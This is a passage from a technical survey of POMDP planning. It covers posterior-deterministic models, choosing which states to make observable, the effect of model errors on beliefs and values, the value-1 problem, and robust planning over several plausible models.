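Fijalkow and colleagues instead study posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Transitions can still be random, but an agent that knows the previous state and its action can tell from the observation which outcome occurred. An agent that learns the state therefore knows it from then on.

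In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, all uncertainty about the state comes from the initial belief, and the number of states the agent considers possible never grows. The faulty machine with a fixed hidden mode is posterior-deterministic, and so is the tiger problem if opening a door ends the run. The unreliable gripper is not, because the robot makes the same observation whether or not it has picked up the parcel.

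Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every such POMDP to any precision. Given a threshold *v* and a margin ε, the algorithm can determine whether the value is at least *v* + ε or below *v*, provided one of the two is true. The worst-case bound on its running time is triply exponential.

The algorithm builds a tree of the beliefs the agent could reach and calculates lower and upper bounds from it. Extending the tree is not enough, because the agent may cycle among the same supports forever without settling its chance of success, so the algorithm also uses three other operations.

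- **Split.** Suppose the agent can stay in a group of supports forever, and its observations there have different probabilities depending on the true state. By staying long enough, it can tell these possibilities apart with any desired confidence. There is no deadline, so the planner can treat each possibility separately, as if the agent already knew which was true. In the tiger problem, the agent can keep listening, so the planner solves the cases "left" and "right" separately and gets a value of 1.
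- **Exit.** If observations in the group cannot distinguish the possibilities, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs while it stays there. The planner compares every way of leaving from each of these beliefs and chooses the best.
- **Cut.** Some possibilities become ever less likely but never disappear. After *n* steps without a failure, the probability that the pump is faulty is 1/(1 + 2^*n*), which falls below 0.01 after seven steps. The planner deletes any probability below ε/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of states.

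Splits and cuts both reduce the number of possible states, and later observations cannot increase it. Each branch of the tree therefore has fewer than *N* of them, and the cuts add a total error of at most ε/2. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the remaining uncertainty shrinks geometrically as the tree gets deeper. In a general POMDP, a random transition could make a ruled-out state possible again after every cut, so the errors could add up without limit.

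### What happens when the designer adds an objective variable

Posterior-determinism survives state augmentation. Suppose the original model is posterior-deterministic, so that *s′* = δ(*s*, *a*, *o*) for some function δ. The objective variable follows the fixed rule *m′* = *f*(*m*, *s*, *a*, *s′*). Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*m′* = *f*(*m*, *s*, *a*, δ(*s*, *a*, *o*)).

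The pair (*s*, *m*), the action and the observation therefore determine the next pair, so the unfolding is posterior-deterministic. If *m* takes finitely many values, the approximation theorem applies. A planner can then approximate the best probability of finishing any reward-machine task in such an environment, or of finishing it within a harm limit, even if the agent sees neither its progress nor the harm. If *m* takes *K* values, the unfolding has up to *K* times as many states as the original, which matters because the bound is triply exponential.

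The result does not cover harm that depends on an unseen random event. In the reactor's second corridor, for example, the robot cannot tell which dose it absorbed. For *f* to be a fixed rule, the environment state must record that dose. The observation then does not determine the next state, so the environment is not posterior-deterministic. The same is true of the reward machine driven by unseen coin flips, for which the problem is undecidable.

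Unfolding a weakly revealing environment can produce one that is not weakly revealing. Suppose a cart carries chemicals through a tunnel and returns to its dock, where a sensor always detects it. On each trip it leaks with probability 0.1, out of sight, and the dock crew refills it without recording how much is missing. The environment is weakly revealing because the agent knows the cart's state every time it docks. Now suppose the unfolding adds a variable *m* that records whether the cart has ever leaked. After ten trips, *m* is still 0 with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The sensor reveals that the cart is at the dock but does not reveal *m*, so the agent considers both (dock, 0) and (dock, 1) possible every time the cart returns, and the unfolding is not weakly revealing.

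Even a strongly revealing environment can lose the property completely. Suppose a camera sometimes shows the cart's exact state, including any leak, but the cart can leak only on its first trip. If the camera shows nothing on that trip, the agent cannot learn from later pictures whether a leak occurred, because they show only the cart's current state and *m* depends on the past.

A designer can restore revelation by making signals reveal the pair. For example, an occasional audit could report both the state of the cart and the total leakage so far. Alternatively, if the objective allows it, *m* could restart at 0 whenever the cart docks, so that the docking signal also reveals *m*.

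### Choosing what to make observable

Sensors cost money, so a designer may want to know which ones matter most. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, call this the optimal observability problem. Given an MDP, a budget *B* and a limit on expected cost, the problem is to decide whether the designer can assign at most *B* distinct observations to the states so that some policy stays within the cost limit.

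In one example, an agent starts in a random cell of a three-by-three grid and must reach the bottom right corner. If it sees its exact position, it needs 2.25 steps on average. Two sensors are enough to match that average if the designer puts them in the other two cells of the right-hand column, because the agent can then move down when it detects a sensor and right when it does not. If the sensors are in the middle and right-hand cells of the top row, the average rises to at least 2.75.

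The general problem is undecidable, because a planner that solved it could also decide whether a POMDP has a policy with cost below a given threshold. Konsta and colleagues therefore consider agents that react only to their current observation. The problem is then NP-complete if the agent must always respond to an observation the same way, and in PSPACE if it may choose at random.

*Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) presents faster methods for these restricted versions. One breaks the POMDP into parts to identify promising sets of observations before testing them. Compared with the 2024 approach, it handled problems about 1,000 times larger and cut running times by a factor of about 100,000.

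An agent without memory may need sensors that an agent with memory could do without. In another example from Konsta and colleagues, the goal is the middle cell in a line of five, and each move works half the time. The agent observes its distance from the goal but not which side it is on. It takes 10 steps on average to reach the goal if it has no memory and chooses its direction at random, but about 4.74 if it remembers its past actions and observations. If the designer uses the same two observations to show the side instead of the distance, the agent does as well without memory as if it could see its exact position.

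## How small errors in the model change the answer

An agent that cannot observe a variable its objective depends on has to infer it from a model. If the model is slightly wrong, the agent may misjudge how much harm it has done or how much of its task is complete, and may never discover the mistake. The size of the effect depends on whether observations can correct the error and on what the objective requires.

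### Errors that build up

Suppose an agent's model gives each step a 0.01 chance of causing harm, but the true chance is 0.02. No sensor detects the harm.

| Steps | Chance of no harm, in the model | Chance of no harm, in fact | Expected harmful steps, in the model | Expected harmful steps, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 1 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.00004 | 5 | 10 |

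The error in the chance of no harm peaks at about 0.25 after 69 steps, then shrinks because some harm becomes nearly certain at either rate. The error in the expected total keeps growing. If the designer lets the agent work only while the estimated chance of harm is at most 0.2, the agent stops after 22 steps, when the true chance is 0.36.

Beliefs about a changing environment can recover from such errors. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, give a condition under which new observations correct a wrong starting belief. Each step multiplies the expected gap between the wrong belief and the correct one by at most

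α = (1 − δ(T)) · (2 − δ(Q)),

provided the wrong belief does not rule out anything the correct one allows. Here δ(T) is the mixing rate, the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and δ(Q) is the smallest overlap between their observation distributions. Both lie between 0 and 1. If a machine switches between two modes with probability 0.3 per step and a sensor identifies the mode correctly 90% of the time, the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.2, so α is 0.4 · 1.8 = 0.72. If a slightly wrong model adds at most ε to the gap at each step, the expected gap then never exceeds ε/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6ε.

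A running total has a mixing rate of 0, so α is at least 1. If no observation depends on the harm, α is exactly 1, and each new error adds to the old ones.

Audits can stop the drift. If an inspector reports the exact total every 20 steps, the agent starts each period from the right number. The audits also help it correct the rate. At the true rate, 1,000 audited steps would typically include about 20 harmful ones. The resulting 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.012 to 0.031, excludes the assumed rate of 0.01.

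### Models that no data can tell apart

Without audits, the agent may be unable to learn the rate at all. Suppose a machine can use coolant X, Y or Z. In model A, X causes one unit of harm per use and Y causes none. In model B, Y causes one unit per use and X causes none. Z is harmless in both models but costs more. The machine's output and gauge readings have the same probabilities in both models, whichever coolant the agent uses.

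| Coolant | Cost per use in model A | Cost per use in model B | Expected cost if A has probability *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of model A after a history *h* is

*p* · Pr(*h* | A) / [*p* · Pr(*h* | A) + (1 − *p*) · Pr(*h* | B)] = *p*,

because Pr(*h* | A) and Pr(*h* | B) are equal. After a million uses, the agent believes exactly what it believed at the start. It should use X if *p* is below 0.3, Y if *p* is above 0.7, and Z in between, so its prior alone decides what it does. An agent that starts with *p* = 0.2 uses X and expects 200 units of harm over 1,000 uses. If A is true, it causes 1,000. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, warn that optimising the average under an arbitrary prior can hide poor behaviour in one of the candidate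 models.

More gauges of the same kind do not help, however precise they are, because their readings also have the same probabilities in both models. A monitored MDP with a permanently hidden reward has the same problem. So does an event detector whose errors may be correlated, if the agent never learns which events occurred.

The agent needs information that differs between the models. It could come from:

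- **An audit.** Suppose an inspector identifies the harmful coolant correctly 80% of the time. Starting from *p* = 0.5, one report that X is harmful raises *p* to 0.8, so the agent switches from Z to Y and its expected cost falls from 0.3 to 0.2 per use. A second, independent report that agrees with the first lowers it to 0.06.
- **A new sensor.** A probe in the drain could detect a residue that only the harmful coolant leaves.
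- **A structural assumption.** If the designer assumes that a coolant causes harm only when it runs hot, existing temperature readings may settle the question. But the same readings cannot test this assumption, so the designer needs some other reason to believe it.

### A value that jumps from one half to one

For some objectives, a tiny error in one probability completely changes the best achievable result, even if the agent is certain of everything else. *Deciding the value 1 problem for probabilistic leaktight automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2015) describes a probabilistic automaton with this property and credits a similar example to Baier, Bertrand and Größer. The value of an automaton is the highest acceptance probability that its words can reach or approach. As a planning problem, the example has five hidden states and a blind agent with two actions, "press" and "wait".

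1. Pressing in the start state leads to a left state or a right state with probability 0.5 each.
2. Pressing in the left state leads to permanent success, and pressing in the right state leads to permanent failure.
3. Waiting in the left state keeps the agent there with probability *x* and otherwise returns it to the start.
4. Waiting in the right state keeps the agent there with probability 1 − *x* and otherwise returns it to the start.

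If the agent presses twice in a row, it succeeds with probability 0.5. It can also press, wait *n* times and press again. The second press then brings success with probability ½ · *x*^*n* and failure with probability ½ · (1 − *x*)^*n*. Otherwise the agent is back at the start, and the same press begins a new round. Success is therefore (*x*/(1 − *x*))^*n* times as likely as failure, and with enough rounds the chance of success approaches

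1 / [1 + ((1 − *x*)/*x*)^*n*].

If *x* is above 0.5, this tends to 1 as *n* grows. If *x* is 0.5 or less, waiting never makes success more likely than failure, so no plan does better than pressing twice. The value is therefore 1 when *x* is above 0.5 and 0.5 otherwise.

Close to the jump, plans whose probability of success approaches 1 are very long. The table shows what the agent needs to make success at least 99 times as likely as failure.

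| *x* | Waits per round | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 12 | about 900 |
| 0.55 | 23 | about 1.9 million |
| 0.51 | 115 | about 8 × 10³³ |

Suppose a designer requires success with probability 0.95 and has data that put *x* between 0.49 and 0.51. The data don't determine whether any plan can meet this requirement. Assuming that *x* is 0.51 is also dangerous, because the plan with 115 waits per round succeeds with probability 0.99 if *x* is 0.51 but only 0.01 if *x* is 0.49. Changing *x* from 0.51 to 0.49 swaps the probabilities of success and failure. Pressing twice succeeds with probability 0.5 in both cases.

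Some requirements of this kind are much less fragile. If the parcel robot's gripper works with any probability above 0, the robot can bring its chance of holding a parcel arbitrarily close to 1 by trying enough times. But no general test separates the fragile cases from the safe ones. Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues (2017) study automata for which the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and show that no algorithm can separate the automata that have value 1 for every choice of these probabilities from those that have value 1 for none.

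Fijalkow (2014) concludes in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* that the Markov monoid algorithm is the best of the partial methods. Its output depends only on which transitions are possible, and it never wrongly reports a value of 1. In the example above, the possible transitions are the same for every *x* strictly between 0 and 1, so the algorithm cannot report a value of 1 even when *x* is 0.9.

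Whether an agent can succeed with probability exactly 1 also depends only on which transitions are possible. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the analysis is therefore robust to errors in the transition probabilities. For the press-and-wait agent, the answer is "no" for every *x* strictly between 0 and 1, since any plan that can succeed can also fail. The designer must still list the possible transitions correctly, because leaving out even one with a probability of one in a million can change the answer.

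### Why deadlines and discounting prevent jumps

The jump can occur only when time is unlimited. Suppose two models differ by at most ε at each step, meaning that the probability of any event involving the next state and observation differs by at most ε. If both models are simulated with the same policy and suitably matched random numbers, they produce different results with probability at most ε per step. Over *n* steps, the two runs differ with probability at most *n*ε. The chance of success under any policy therefore differs by at most *n*ε between the models, as does the best achievable chance.

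If the model's error is at most ε per step, an agent that uses it to plan and update its beliefs loses at most 2nε over n steps, because it may overrate its own plan by up to nε and underrate the best plan by the same amount. For harm rates of 0.01 and 0.011 per step, the bound nε limits the difference in the chance of no harm over 100 steps to 0.1, and the actual difference is about 0.035. For rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the bound reaches 1 after 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing.

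With discounting and rewards between 0 and 1, the value of a policy changes by at most

ε · Σ *t*γ^*t* = εγ / (1 − γ)².

For ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.09 at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10, and 9.9 at γ = 0.99, where the highest possible return is 100. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so a designer who sets γ very close to 1 to approximate an undiscounted objective loses most of the guarantee.

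In *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025) prove explicit bounds that also cover continuous states. They treat two kinds of agent separately. One updates its beliefs with the correct model but follows a policy designed for an approximate one, while the other uses the approximate model for both its beliefs and its policy. Either may also start from a wrong prior. *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control* (2018) gives conditions under which the best discounted cost changes continuously with the prior. In the coolant problem, this helps only an agent whose prior is already nearly right, because ordinary observations don't bring its beliefs any closer to the truth.

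Continuity also depends on how the designer measures the error. *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control* (2018) shows that the best cost can jump if the approximate model approaches the true one only in a weaker sense, which treats outcomes as close when their numerical values are close. A hard cap on a total can cause such a jump. Suppose the reactor robot may absorb 6 units of radiation, and its best route gives exactly 3 in the first corridor and 3 on the stairs. If the corridor really gives 3.01, every run exceeds the cap, and the chance of success falls from 1 to 0. A penalty proportional to the total dose would change by only about 0.17%. The bounds above do not apply to this error because a certain dose of 3 and a certain dose of 3.01 have no outcome in common, which makes ε equal to 1. A designer can guard against the error by planning for a cap slightly below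 the real one.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

The main reply to model error is robust planning. The designer specifies a set of plausible models, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over policies π of [min over models M in the set of V_M(π)].

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the set as all transition probabilities plausible given the data, such as those within a distance ε of an estimate. For the drifting total, the set could be the audited interval of 0.012 to 0.031. An agent that must keep its chance of harm at or below 0.2 would plan for 0.031 and stop after 7 steps. If it knew the true rate of 0.02, it could safely take 11 steps.

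The set of models can also be a short list. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird. It shows that a planner can store the model's identity in the hidden state, which turns the search for the worst model into a search for the worst prior. In the coolant problem, all priors between 0.3 and 0.7 are tied for worst, and the robust policy is to use Z at a cost of 0.3 per use. If Z were unavailable, always using X or always using Y would cost 1 per use in one of the models, while choosing between them with equal probability would cost 0.5 on average in both. Brice and colleagues prove that with *n* models, a random mixture of at most *n* deterministic policies is enough.

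Planners must also decide whether to assume that the true model stays fixed. Many methods let the worst-case model change at every step and choose its probabilities independently for each state and action. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, argue that this can be too cautious. Suppose a perfect audit shows that X is the harmful coolant. If the model is fixed, the agent can use Y at no cost from then on. If the model can change at every step, the audit gives no information about the next use, so the agent keeps paying for Z. Choosing the probabilities independently also allows a case in which X and Y are both harmful, which neither of the original models contains.

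Recent methods for fixed sets of models differ mainly in scale.

- **Bovy and colleagues** adapted a standard POMDP planner. On rock-sampling problems, planning for two models together took 2 to 5 times as long as solving each separately, and planning for four took 65 times as long. The robust policy earned nearly as much as policies designed for the individual models, and much more than a policy designed for the wrong one.
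- **Brice and colleagues** proved that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single POMDP. Their exact planner solved a problem with 574 states, 35 models and a horizon of 5 in about 13 minutes, while the earlier planner did not finish in an hour. The longest horizon they solved was 7.
- **Galesloot and colleagues** handled over 130,000 models by repeatedly finding the worst model for the current policy and improving the policy on it. On their largest problem, the best competing method achieved 64% of their method's value. That method had trained on only ten models, but theirs still achieved 91% when it trained on the same ten. On an easier problem with 140 models, simply averaging over ten of them worked slightly better. Their method has no guarantee of finding the best robust policy.

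In the rock-sampling problems, caution reduced the reward only slightly because the robot can check the rocks and learn which model is true. In the coolant problem, the agent cannot learn which model is true, so it takes a penalty for using Z every time, even though X or Y would carry no penalty. The robust value also depends on the chosen set of models. For the press-and-wait agent, it is 0.5 if the set is *x* between 0.49 and 0.51, but 1 if the set is *x* between 0.51 and 0.53.

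Robust planning does not remove the computational limits either. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of models in which the probabilities can change at every step. For these models, deciding whether an agent can stay safe with probability as close to 1 as desired is EXPTIME-complete, and the same question about reaching a target is undecidable.

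### How much error a policy can tolerate

A designer who doesn't know how wrong the model might be can start from a finished policy and calculate how much model error it can tolerate. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, do this for sensor models, which can become wrong as calibration drifts. They look for the largest error at which the policy's value is guaranteed to stay above a chosen threshold. The worst-case value never rises as the allowed error grows, so an algorithm can find this limit by repeatedly halving the range of candidate error sizes.

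After two operations of the possibly faulty machine, the agent can either repair all the harm, which lowers its return by 0.6, or accept a penalty of 1 per unit of harm. It repairs only if the test reads "bad". If the test is right with probability *q* in both modes, the expected return is *q* − 1.3, or −0.4 at the assumed accuracy of 0.9. Always repairing gives −0.6. The test-based policy does at least as well if *q* is 0.7 or more, so the assumed accuracy can be up to 0.2 too high before always repairing becomes better.

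Kraske and colleagues consider errors that stay fixed and errors that can vary with the agent's history. For a policy with finite memory, varying errors are easier to analyse because the algorithm can look for the worst error separately in each memory state. This takes polynomial time, while analysing fixed errors can take up to exponential time. Their implementations, which approximate some of the values, handled problems with tens of thousands of states.
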